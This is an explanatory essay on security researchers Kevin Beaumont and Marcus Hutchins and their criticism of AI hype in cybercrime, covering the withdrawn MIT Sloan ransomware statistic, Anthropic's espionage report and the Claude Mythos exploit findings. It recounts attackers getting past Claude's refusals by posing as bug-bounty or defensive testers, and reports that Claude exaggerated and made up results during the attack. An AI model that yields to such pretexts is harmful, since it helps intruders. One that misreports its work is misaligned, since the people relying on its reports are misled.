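# Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins on AI hype in cybersecurity

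## Who Beaumont and Hutchins are, and what Hutchins first argued about AI malware

Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins are British security researchers who dispute the claim that artificial intelligence has transformed cybercrime. They accuse security companies, AI companies and some academics of threat inflation, which means making the danger look larger or newer than the evidence shows, and they say these groups often profit from it. The dispute dates from the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when security firms began publishing demonstrations of malicious code it had produced. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Beaumont and Hutchins often agree, but they write separately, and Hutchins made the early argument.

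Beaumont's authority comes from defending networks. l33tdawg (2020), in *Guy who named 'BlueKeep' Windows flaw joins Microsoft Threat Protection*, described him as a widely quoted expert who had run large security operations centres, the teams that monitor and respond to an organisation's alerts. In that role, he wrote about new attacks on his blog, DoublePulsar, and he posts on Mastodon as GossiTheDog. He named BlueKeep, a flaw that could let malware spread from one Windows machine to another without any user action. In 2020 he joined the Microsoft group responsible for Defender antivirus, which surprised people because he had been wary of security vendors.

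Hutchins started on the other side. He once wrote banking trojans, programs that steal bank logins, and in CyberScoop's *Reality check*, an early 2023 article on ChatGPT, he put his time as a malware developer at a decade. By about 2016 he was a security analyst. He took apart the malware behind botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and looked for ways to monitor the attackers' control servers, as he explained in Darknet Diaries' *MalwareTech*. In 2017, aged 22 and working for the Los Angeles firm Kryptos Logic, he stopped WannaCry, ransomware that was spreading around the world by itself and that a since-withdrawn paper would later call AI-powered. He had activated its kill switch by accident, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Marcus Hutchins?*

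McClary (2025) announced in *Expel accelerates threat intelligence program to turn signal into shield* that Hutchins would work day to day with Expel on malware analysis and threat hunting. He is now its Principal Threat Researcher. Expel sells managed detection and response, a service that watches customers' systems and stops intrusions, so it gains when customers believe that ordinary monitoring still works. But it also sells AI defences, and in Finch's (2026) press release, *Expel extends coverage to every stage of the threat lifecycle*, its chief strategy officer, Justin Bajko, warned that AI-powered attackers are "operating at machine speed". Hutchins's scepticism is somewhat more credible because it conflicts with that sales pitch.

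### How a ransomware attack runs, and what "AI-powered" can mean

Ransomware locks or steals an organisation's data so that attackers can demand payment. Attackers first need initial access, a way into the network such as a stolen password or an unpatched device, which they often get from someone else. *SocGholish* (Kreza, 2025) describes a trade divided among specialists, including access brokers, the people behind malware loaders (small programs that fetch larger ones), and the operators who work inside the network. The operators look for other machines and administrators' passwords, move through the network, copy out data worth threatening to publish, and finally encrypt files on as many machines as they can reach.

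Darktrace's *Tracking a Dragon* follows one such case at a manufacturer in August 2025. An infected device scanned the network and tried to guess administrators' passwords. Then nothing happened for eight days. When the attackers returned, several devices began encrypting files across the network, and ransom notes appeared. The encrypting program is a small part of the attack, and the attackers can have it ready long before they break in. Hutchins repeatedly relies on this point.

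People who call such an attack "AI-powered" may mean one of three things. In the loosest sense, the group behind the attack uses AI for something, such as translating ransom notes, even if AI had no part in that attack. In an AI-assisted attack, people used AI for some of the work, such as writing code or phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money). In an AI-run attack, AI agents carried out most of the steps, while people set goals or approved stages. Counting the groups that use AI for anything therefore doesn't show how many attacks AI ran.

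Real cases can fall between the last two. Hutchins and his Expel colleague Aaron Walton gave an interview in April 2026, and Finch (2026) published the transcript in *AI malware*. In it, Walton described an intruder who had used Claude, Anthropic's model, for much of the work of hacking Mexican government bodies. The intruder got in mostly through known flaws that the victims could have patched. In Walton's view, Claude's contribution was to let one person do the work of a team.

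### The 2023 essay on ChatGPT

Hutchins blogs as MalwareTech. His post *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023) answers early predictions about AI and cybercrime, beginning with the one he encountered most often, that AI would let unskilled people build advanced malware.

Hutchins replied that ChatGPT was bad at programming. It could produce fragments of code, but it lost track when he asked it to join them. He published one attempt, a program meant to steal cookies (the files that keep a user logged in to websites) from the Chrome browser. It had a placeholder where the user's name belonged and looked in a folder that was wrong for his computer. It read Chrome's cookie database as a plain file, didn't decrypt the contents, and printed the result on the screen without sending it anywhere. Hutchins spotted these faults because he knew how such programs work, but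 a beginner wouldn't have known why the code failed. He told CyberScoop that even he needed three hours to get something functional. He thought other experts were fooling themselves because they didn't notice how much they contributed: "People who understand dev are showing it doing dev."

Hutchins's better argument is that criminals didn't need ChatGPT to get malware, however good its code was. ChatGPT learned from public code, so a beginner could already find the malware they might request by searching the web, and hacking forums offered custom development for money. The threat in the headlines depended on criminals who knew how to design malware but couldn't search for existing code.

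In the same CyberScoop article, Drew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raised a concern that this argument does not address. He worried that ChatGPT might guide people through an intrusion using tools already available online, with no need for new malware. If beginners don't know what to do with those tools, getting them for free does not help much, but patient instruction might.

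Hutchins next addressed polymorphic malware, which rewrites its own code so that no two copies look alike. The security company CyberArk had claimed that ChatGPT could produce such malware and that it would evade security products. Hutchins explained that different instructions can produce the same result. For example, a program can get the number 2 by loading it directly, by loading 1 and adding 1, or by loading 3 and subtracting 1. Antivirus software once recognised malware only by its code, so every variation needed a new rule, but products had long since added other methods, especially monitoring what a program does. Hutchins also pointed out that CyberArk's sample code did not work, and that criminals could already buy "crypting services" that disguise malware far better.

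Hutchins was flippant about phishing. He argued that criminals already had Google Translate and cheap human translators, and that a convincing fake takes little writing because anyone can copy the code of a genuine company email and swap the text. This refutes the claim that AI makes good phishing possible, but is weaker against the claim that AI makes it cheaper. Asaf Cidon, a computer scientist at Columbia University who advises the security firm Barracuda, told CyberScoop that ChatGPT "reduces the investment required". Hutchins has since moved some way towards Cidon's view. In the 2026 interview he said it was not hard to predict that automatic writing would bring larger phishing campaigns, though he denied that there had ever been a shortage of malware.

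Hutchins refused to count forum posts as evidence that criminals were using ChatGPT, because security marketing had spent months presenting it as a hacking tool. Criminals discussed it as a result, and people then cited the discussion as proof. Later research largely supports his view that criminals made little use of AI. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reports fewer than 100 posts about AI on two forums, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. University of Edinburgh researchers, with colleagues at Cambridge and Strathclyde, used a database of more than 100 million posts and found that most cybercriminals struggled to adopt AI.

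In the same study, the two uses that worked best were hiding patterns that defenders look for and running social media bots for harassment and fraud. The result for bots fits Hutchins's essay better than the result for hiding does, because he granted at the end that language models might help businesses built on conversation, such as troll farms and tech support scams.

Hutchins expected filters against malicious requests to improve along with the models and to remain far too hard for a beginner to bypass. That prediction has held up poorly. In Walton's account of the Mexican case, the intruder told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and had no serious trouble with refusals.

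### A test at three levels of skill

In the April 2026 interview, Hutchins described a test he had run. He first used AI with the knowledge he had from more than fifteen years of writing and dissecting malware. Then he used it while pretending to know little about coding and nothing about malware.

When Hutchins posed as a novice, he tended to get malware that did not work. When he posed as someone who can code a bit, he got malware built on very common techniques, which antivirus software was likely to detect. He explained that the models tend to reproduce what appears most often in their training text, and the most common malware methods are also the ones defenders detect most. As an expert, he could hand over the dull parts and finish a little sooner, but the AI gave him no new technique or way past detection that he could not have found himself.

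Hutchins gave no sample size and no list of models, so nobody can repeat the test or tell how much of the result came from weak models. Having an expert play the beginner is also odd, because a real beginner might have given up sooner or kept asking the model to fix the program until it ran.

Hutchins also has evidence from malware he has examined. Root Evidence's *AI Malware Woes* relays his posts about AI-generated samples that recycle techniques from 2009, and about a state-backed group whose malware was full of emoji, which human programmers do not put in code. But his sample is biased, because analysts recognise AI-written malware by its blunders and so would miss the good examples. Hutchins himself said that he often cannot tell who or what wrote a program, because compiling it (turning it into machine code) strips away most of the clues.

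Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, summed up the interview for Expel as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more attackers can do more things cheaply, but without gaining new powers. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) puts the skill an attacker needs much lower than Hutchins does. It argues that most current AI systems can carry out attacks automatically and increasingly need only minimal prompting, although skilled attackers still get more out of them. If so, the novice result matters less than it seems, because someone who can leave the attack to an AI agent does not have to know whether a piece of malware is any good.

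### WormGPT and malware that rewrites itself

When Hutchins argues that criminals would need specialised models for serious hacking, people point to WormGPT, a chatbot for would-be hackers. He calls it an open-source model with instructions to behave like a hacker, and says that using it is "like trying to paint your house with a toothbrush". He argues that criminals lack the money, computing power and researchers to build a strong hacking model. States have all three, and he thinks they have probably built such models already. That seems right, but a criminal who can talk a commercial model into helping doesn't need WormGPT, so its poor quality is weak evidence about what criminals can do.

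In 2026, claims about self-rewriting malware still annoyed Hutchins the most. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does as it runs, such as which files it opens and which other programs it interferes with. Ransomware has to open and encrypt many files, however many times AI has rewritten its code. Self-rewriting code also works well without AI, so he saw no reason for criminals to adopt a worse version that uses it.

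Some attackers have tried anyway. FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report*, a summary of findings by the incident response firm Mandiant, lists two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query language models while running to change their own behaviour and avoid detection. Hutchins's objection holds for malware that changes only its code, but applies less easily to malware that changes what it does. Such malware must still steal or encrypt something in the end, which limits how much it can vary.

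### Which of his reasons depend on the model

Much of the 2023 essay rests on what ChatGPT could not do at the time. Hutchins generalized from such limits in MalwareTech's *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025). He argued that language models match statistical patterns and do not reason, that more data and bigger models had stopped bringing noticeable gains, and that the technology had "capped out" or soon would. He added that a breakthrough could change this and that he was open to being proved wrong.

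He was wrong about the ceiling. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR has found that this length doubles within months on its tasks, which are largely software. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has since grown many times over, so writing a working cookie stealer is a small task by comparison.

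The models' tendency towards common techniques may last longer, since it comes from how they learn. The Hacker News' *Why AI Does Not Need to Be Innovative* (2026) compares a language model to a GPS that always suggests the standard route. But it also acknowledges that newer reasoning models have started to find complex flaws spread across separate parts of a program.

Hutchins's claims about what attackers need are stronger, because better AI models wouldn't change them. Malware was easy to get before AI. Attackers write it ahead of time, so writing it in three hours instead of three months leaves the victim no worse off. Botnets of millions of machines existed without AI, and intruders already got into networks easily because organisations neglected basic security. Walton added that malware is no threat without a way to deliver it and servers to control it.

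These claims assume that AI is used only to write the malware. If it also scans the network, guesses passwords and moves from machine to machine, the time it saves attackers leaves defenders less time to respond. Hutchins doubts that a language model can do this without a human operator, and much of his later argument depends on that doubt.

The security writer Daniel Miessler debated Hutchins for two hours in 2025. In *An AI Debate with Marcus Hutchins*, Miessler described their positions as nearly polar opposites. By his account, Hutchins thinks AI is "basically autocomplete", while Miessler considers it the most important technology humans have ever built. "Autocomplete" is Miessler's summary, but it is close to what Hutchins wrote about pattern matching that August.

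*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) attributes LLMs' success at penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a system to find its weaknesses, partly to the work's reliance on pattern matching, which is what the models do best. So Hutchins could be right about how the models work and still underrate what they can do to a network. He leaves a little room for that. Asked in April 2026 to rate the threat of AI malware from one to ten, he gave it a three for the models of the day and perhaps a five for any released in the next two years, while Walton gave it a six.

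## The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper on AI and ransomware, 2025

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) attributed 80.83% of the ransomware incidents recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI, a threat that Hutchins had been playing down. The figure appeared in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Michael Siegel directs MIT Sloan's cybersecurity research group, and Sander Zeijlemaker is a research affiliate at MIT. Their co-authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, work for Safe Security. Baxi co-founded the company, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

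The claim got stronger with each retelling, starting in the paper itself. The 80.83% is the share of attacks by "threat actors utilizing AI", meaning groups that supposedly use AI for something. In the executive summary, Siegel and colleagues turned this into a claim about the attacks themselves, "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and added that AI was already automating whole attack sequences with little human involvement.

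MIT Sloan publicised the paper in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a digest of The Register's report. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published by SecureWorld, a news site for security professionals, that the attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that criminals were deploying AI agents able to run a campaign from reconnaissance to extortion. At the news site Mugglehead, Dunne reprinted the paper's chart of ransomware groups and linked to a story about a hacker who had used Claude in a crime spree. The link to a real case made the statistic look more solid than it was.

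Beaumont attacked the paper on his blog in his series CyberSlop, named after his word for baseless AI threat claims that people publish for profit under a trusted name. He called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", a phrase TechRadar used in the headline of *Well, that is awkward*. He said the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group uses AI. He also said the claim was false, citing his own monitoring of many of these groups.

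Hutchins agreed in a LinkedIn post, writing that he had burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methods. In his reading, the authors counted an attack as AI use if the group behind it was known to use AI for anything, and they never explained how they knew that a group used AI. He had tracked many of the groups in his day job.

MIT then took the paper off its website. TechRadar reported that the notice in its place said the paper was being updated "based on some recent reviews", and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* also reported that a revised version was being prepared. The notice identified no error, so the critics' case has to be judged on the paper itself.

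### Where the 80.83% comes from

Siegel and colleagues published yearly counts of attacks by ten ransomware groups. They did not add up the columns, but doing so explains the headline figure.

| Group | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks in 2024 | In the 80.83%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 344 | 340 | No |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No |
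| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Yes |
| **All ten** | **2,751** | **2,811** | |
| **The eight counted as AI-enabled** | **2,262** | **2,272** | |

The authors presented 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware incidents, but it is the sum of the 2024 column, which covers only ten chosen groups. Clop is missing, although the authors elsewhere called it a strong example of AI-powered ransomware. Subtracting Play's 340 attacks and Medusa's 199 leaves 2,272, which is 80.83% of 2,811. The famous statistic is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten groups. It doesn't measure their share of all ransomware attacks, or the share that involved AI.

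The authors probably subtracted Play and Medusa because neither is on the paper's separate list of 29 attackers that use AI. But the heading over the ten-group table labels all ten "AI associated", which would have made the answer 100%. Under a chart of the same groups, the authors wrote that the ten accounted for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If that were right, there would have been about 3,500 attacks in all, and the eight groups' share would fall to about 65%.

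The counts don't support the dramatic surge that Siegel and colleagues described either. Attacks by the ten groups rose by only 2% between 2023 and 2024, and the eight supposedly AI-enabled groups added ten attacks between them. Their share fell from 82.2% to 80.8%, which by the paper's method would mean that AI's part in ransomware shrank slightly.

Hutchins's more fundamental objection is that the paper labels a group as AI-enabled and then counts all of its attacks as AI-enabled, a problem that would remain even if the ten groups had been all the groups in the world. This method is especially unsuitable for LockBit, the largest group in the table, because it rents its ransomware to outside operators known as affiliates. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory on LockBit from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, notes that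 these affiliates are numerous and unconnected and that their methods vary significantly. If one affiliate had used ChatGPT to tidy up a ransom note, the paper would have counted all 815 LockBit attacks as AI-enabled.

Measuring AI use would require examining individual attacks, and the paper contains no such examination for any of the 2,811. It also gives no source for the counts. Researchers often take such counts from leak sites, where gangs name victims who won't pay. CISA cautions that LockBit's leak sites show only some of its victims, and that a name may appear months after the attack.

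### What the footnotes support

Hutchins was a little unfair to say the authors never explained how they identified AI users, since each of the eight groups has a footnote. But following those footnotes reveals problems.

The authors cited CISA advisories for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, four groups that account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. Beaumont wrote that CISA had never mentioned AI anywhere, which was very nearly correct.

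CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), the advisory on RansomHub, doesn't mention AI. It describes affiliates who get in through phishing, known software flaws and password spraying, which here means trying passwords on accounts exposed in earlier data breaches. They take attack code from public sites such as GitHub, much as Hutchins had argued in 2023 that criminals could. One of the flaws they exploit dates from 2017. The advisory also says the group started in February 2024, which conflicts with a table that attributes 117 attacks to it in 2023. The table may include attacks by the group's predecessors, Cyclops and Knight, but the authors didn't say so.

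CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023, updated February 2024), which covers ALPHV, does not mention AI either. It does describe skilled social engineering, which people often suspect involves AI. ALPHV's affiliates researched a company, then phoned or texted its employees, posing as the IT helpdesk, and persuaded them to give up their passwords.

The LockBit advisory is the exception to Beaumont's claim. On page 22 of 29, in a passage about training staff, CISA and its partners warn that systems such as ChatGPT make malicious emails harder to tell from real ones. This is general phishing advice and is not tied to LockBit. For LockBit itself, they list many ordinary tools, many of them free and legal, and describe a point-and-click interface that let people with less technical skill use the ransomware without a language model.

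The cited source offers no support for the label for the 1,518 attacks by LockBit, RansomHub and ALPHV. The notes for the smaller groups look hardly better. For Akira's 314 attacks in 2024, the authors cited a page on a site called AkiraDecryptor, but its title is a prediction about the following year, that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". The note for Cactus points to a Darktrace article about how defenders detected and stopped the ransomware, and the one for DragonForce points to a page about a single attack on a company called EvoEvents.

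That leaves FunkSec. Its footnote points to a Check Point report whose title describes the group as "powered by AI", so this source does make the claim it was cited for. FunkSec accounted for 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%. That figure is an upper limit, since a group that uses AI may not use it in every attack.

### WannaCry, Emotet and the better evidence

Other parts of the paper weakened the claim further. Siegel and colleagues apparently mistook automation for AI when they gave WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". WannaCry, which Hutchins was famous for stopping, spread by following fixed instructions to find machines with a particular Windows flaw and copy itself onto them. Worms had worked like that for decades.

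The same confusion runs through the paper's list of what AI-powered ransomware can do. The list gives Emotet as an example of AI-assisted spread. Beaumont objected that Emotet had not existed for many years, but the bigger problem is the description, in which Emotet guesses weak passwords and scans for badly configured systems. The paper calls these features "AI-like". It includes REvil for setting ransoms according to what victims could afford, and Conti for looking for backups to destroy. LockBit 3.0 supposedly used "AI models" to choose when to encrypt files, but it often chose nights, weekends and holidays, which doesn't require AI.

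Other examples came from laboratories. The authors described EyeSpy as malware that automates reconnaissance and evasion, but their own footnote shows that it is a security company's proof of concept. Near the end of the paper they acknowledged drawing on functions "observed in controlled environments", which someone who read only the summary would not have known.

The paper's better evidence has the least to do with ransomware. Its list of 29 attackers cites a February 2024 Microsoft report on how hacking groups were using AI, and the paper also cites an OpenAI report from that October and news articles about malware that appeared to be AI-written. These are reasonable sources for AI-assisted attacks, but only nine of the 29 attackers are labeled as ransomware. Most of the others are fraudsters and state-backed spies, and none of their activity counts toward the 80.83%.

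### Beaumont's evidence from incident response

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that firms called in after attacks keep finding the same causes. Intruders misuse passwords stolen by other malware, or they exploit unpatched devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. Beaumont, who does incident response work himself, wrote that any serious company in the field would report these "classics" more than three years into the generative AI boom. He concluded that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

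Beaumont's data is good evidence of how attackers get in, but weaker evidence of whether they used AI. An investigator can see that someone exploited an unpatched firewall, but usually can't see whether that person had help from a chatbot. Even the Claude-assisted break-in at Mexican government bodies would count as a classic method on a list of entry methods. Defenders can use the data to decide what to fix, and it counts heavily against the idea of a new kind of attack, but it can't show that AI assistance is rare.

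His conclusion is more defensible if "generative AI ransomware" means ransomware that runs on a language model. The best-known example in 2025 was PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a New York university's research project that nobody had used in a real attack, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). In SC Media UK, Robert McArdle of Trend Micro said that samples with built-in AI prompts for finding and encrypting files also came from academic research. Rik Ferguson of Forescout called the headlines "mostly hyperbole". Both men work for security vendors, which suggests that the industry is less uniform than Beaumont and Hutchins sometimes make it sound.

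### Who gains from the claim

Beaumont's anger in the CyberSlop post is mostly about money. He pointed out that Safe Security sells an AI agent product, which it advertises as developed with MIT, and that it was using the paper as evidence of the problem it claims the product solves. He also wrote that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on the company's technical advisory board, and that the paper did not disclose this. In places he shortened the term to "board", which could suggest the directors who control a company. Advisers have no such control, so the full term is more accurate.

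The title page shows part of the connection by naming Safe Security as the employer of two of the four authors. But the paper has no statement of interests disclosing the advisory seats, so a reader would assume the two MIT authors were independent of the company.

The text also favours Safe Security in its recommendations. Siegel and colleagues included AI-driven risk quantification, a type of software the company sells, which estimates how much damage a weakness could cause. They cited a post on Safe Security's own website, titled *How SAFE Is Transforming Cyber Risk Management for a Secure Digital Future*, as the source for the software's benefits. The recommendation came after a statistic that made such software seem urgently needed.

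Beaumont argues more broadly that vendors earn less from basic security than from new products. Patching devices and protecting passwords is dull work with tools that most organisations already own, whereas a new threat creates a new budget. Hutchins describes a similar pressure in MalwareTech, writing that vendors compete to publish "anything remotely AI-shaped" and that this distorts even experts' sense of how common AI attacks are. A university adds a reputation for having no product to sell, which vendors can't produce for themselves.

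A financial incentive doesn't prove a claim false. People with something to sell are sometimes right, and the 80.83% figure would be just as wrong if nobody had profited from it. Incentives are more useful for explaining how such a weak figure spread so widely. Anyone could have checked the addition in five minutes and read the CISA advisories for free, but those who repeated the figure had little reason to do either.

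Siegel and colleagues wrote that a significant portion of attacks exploit unpatched software, misconfigured systems and stolen credentials, which is close to Beaumont's own list. As a remedy, they proposed self-patching systems, "self-healing" code and other AI-driven automation, whereas Beaumont would have organisations do the ordinary work.

That passage also disproves Hutchins's most sweeping statement about the paper, that "Not a single claim in this report is factual". The remark about unpatched software is factual, and so is the claim that FunkSec used AI, if Check Point is right. Beaumont's "without any evidence" is too strong for the same reason, though the exception covers only 74 of 2,272 attacks. Both men were right about the headline claim but careless about the rest, which matters because the threat can be real even if the paper is weak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’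 Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* is sceptical of the hype but cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. The centre expected the biggest change to come in finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, a use of AI not included in the 80.83% figure.

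## Their criticism of Anthropic's espionage report and of Claude Mythos, 2025–2026

The MIT paper examined no individual attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) draws on the company's own records to describe one, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

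If Anthropic's account is accurate, these were AI-run attacks. The attackers had built a program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to copies of Claude. An operator entered a target and told Claude that the work was a defensive test for a security firm. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, then waited for a person to approve the attack. Once inside, it collected passwords and certificates, tested where they worked and searched databases for valuable material. A person made the final decision about what to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes.

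The 80 to 90% figure depends on what counts as work. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. The figure therefore seems to cover running the attacks but not preparing them. Anthropic inferred it partly from the pace of requests, which reached several operations a second. That pace rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't show how much Claude decided and how much was done by the framework's ordinary code, which tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next.

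Klein called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and estimated that it would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found.

### What Beaumont's objections would show

The day after the report came out, Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that it had no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as file fingerprints and server addresses) that let others check for the same attack. He said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and concluded that defenders could do nothing with the report.

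He was right about the indicators, because without them other organisations can't search their networks for the same intruders, and outside researchers can't test the attribution to China. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. Everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's word.

Publishing the indicators wouldn't have settled the argument about AI, though, because a server address can show where an attack came from but not whether a person or Claude chose the next command. The evidence for that is in Anthropic's logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for details closer to that evidence: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had to intervene. She also credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

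Beaumont and Anthropic agree about the tools. Anthropic wrote that the group relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", such as network scanners and password crackers. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* quotes Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". But a network scanner sends the same traffic whether a person or an AI starts it, so the use of known tools doesn't refute a claim about which of them did the work. Their use does suggest that existing detection rules should still work.

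The use of known tools also makes the case more worrying in one respect. In 2023, Drew Lohn worried that a chatbot might guide people through an intrusion using tools they could already download. In this case, Claude operated the tools itself. The group had the skill to build the framework, but someone without that skill could reuse one like it.

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* is the fullest reply to the charge that defenders learned nothing. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, argued that cynicism "creates blind spots" because only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models, so a defender who dismisses their reports loses the best available evidence of how close autonomous attacks are. That seems right for planning, even if the reports produce no new detection rules. Forrester conceded that the reports are also marketing, and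 that attackers mostly add AI to old methods. It then advised security chiefs to use the reports as "ammo" to get more budget, which is close to the behaviour Beaumont objects to.

Other sceptics pointed to the low success rate. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often human teams break into similar targets, and CyberScoop confused attempts with successes by reporting that the group had breached at least 30 organisations. In the same article, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a better question about why a Chinese state group would use Claude. She would have expected such a group to build its own model and keep it hidden, and suspected that this one wanted attention. If states have built their own hacking models, as Hutchins suspects, Anthropic can't see most of what they do, and its report is a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

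### Claude Mythos and the OpenBSD crash

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet, in every major operating system and web browser.

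Their first detailed example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When data arrives over the internet with pieces missing, the receiving computer tells the sender which ranges it has, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range made sense, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so extreme that the arithmetic overflowed and OpenBSD treated the same number as both too low and too high. It would then delete the only entry in the list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash.

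Hutchins made a video about this example. Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026) reports that he identified the flaw as a null pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points nowhere. This usually crashes the program without giving an attacker control, so he didn't consider the discovery a major achievement. Beaumont summarised the video for people who wouldn't watch it: "you spent $20k of VC money to find a crash as the flagship vuln."

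This is a fair description of the OpenBSD flaw. Carlini and colleagues claimed only that attackers could crash machines repeatedly, which can still take down a company's network but is far less serious than remote code execution, where attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. It is less fair about the price, because the sum of under $20,000 paid for a thousand runs that also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

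Beaumont also wrote that Anthropic "only reached a crash", which is wrong if it refers to the research as a whole. In the same report, Carlini and colleagues described a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that allowed remote code execution. FreeBSD's file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes from incoming requests into a space with room for 96. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which let an attacker change what code the machine ran. Without human help after the initial instructions, Mythos used the flaw to gain full control of the server without a password. Its attack was too long for one request, so it split the attack across six.

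FreeBSD was an unusually easy target because the protections that normally block this kind of attack did not apply. Outside researchers had also shown that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, could exploit the flaw with human guidance. On Linux, Mythos failed to turn any of the flaws it found into a remote attack, even after several thousand scans, but it did write exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

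In the Firefox test, Mythos produced working exploits for flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the exploits ran against a test program without Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. The test shows a large improvement in writing exploits, but it did not produce 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's computer.

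Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked Mythos for a remote code execution exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Their account is hard to reconcile with Hutchins's experiment, in which he posed as a novice and mostly got broken malware. It is an anecdote, and engineers at an AI company aren't typical beginners, but their lack of formal training was real.

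### Money, tools and what criminals need

Hutchins's larger argument in the video was that flaws survive because the people who could find them have too little incentive to look, not because they lack tools. AI doesn't remove the problem, he said, since somebody still has to pay for the search. He also noted that the $20,000 was the price of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and that this price may differ from the cost of running the computers.

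This explains how a flaw can sit in free software for 27 years. But if the obstacle is a lack of money, a cheaper search matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos had taken hours to finish exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Hutchins's argument is stronger against the claim that Mythos found flaws beyond human ability than against the claim that it changes how many flaws people find.

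He was more cautious in a May discussion with two Expel colleagues, published as a transcript in *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development* (Garrison, 2026). He hadn't been able to try Mythos, thought there was "probably" an advance, and said that Anthropic had published little comparing it with Opus. He was wrong about exploits, since Anthropic had published the Firefox test and had also run its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Mythos achieved full control of the program's execution on ten targets, and Opus 4.6 on none. But Anthropic gave no similar comparison of what each model could find for the same money.

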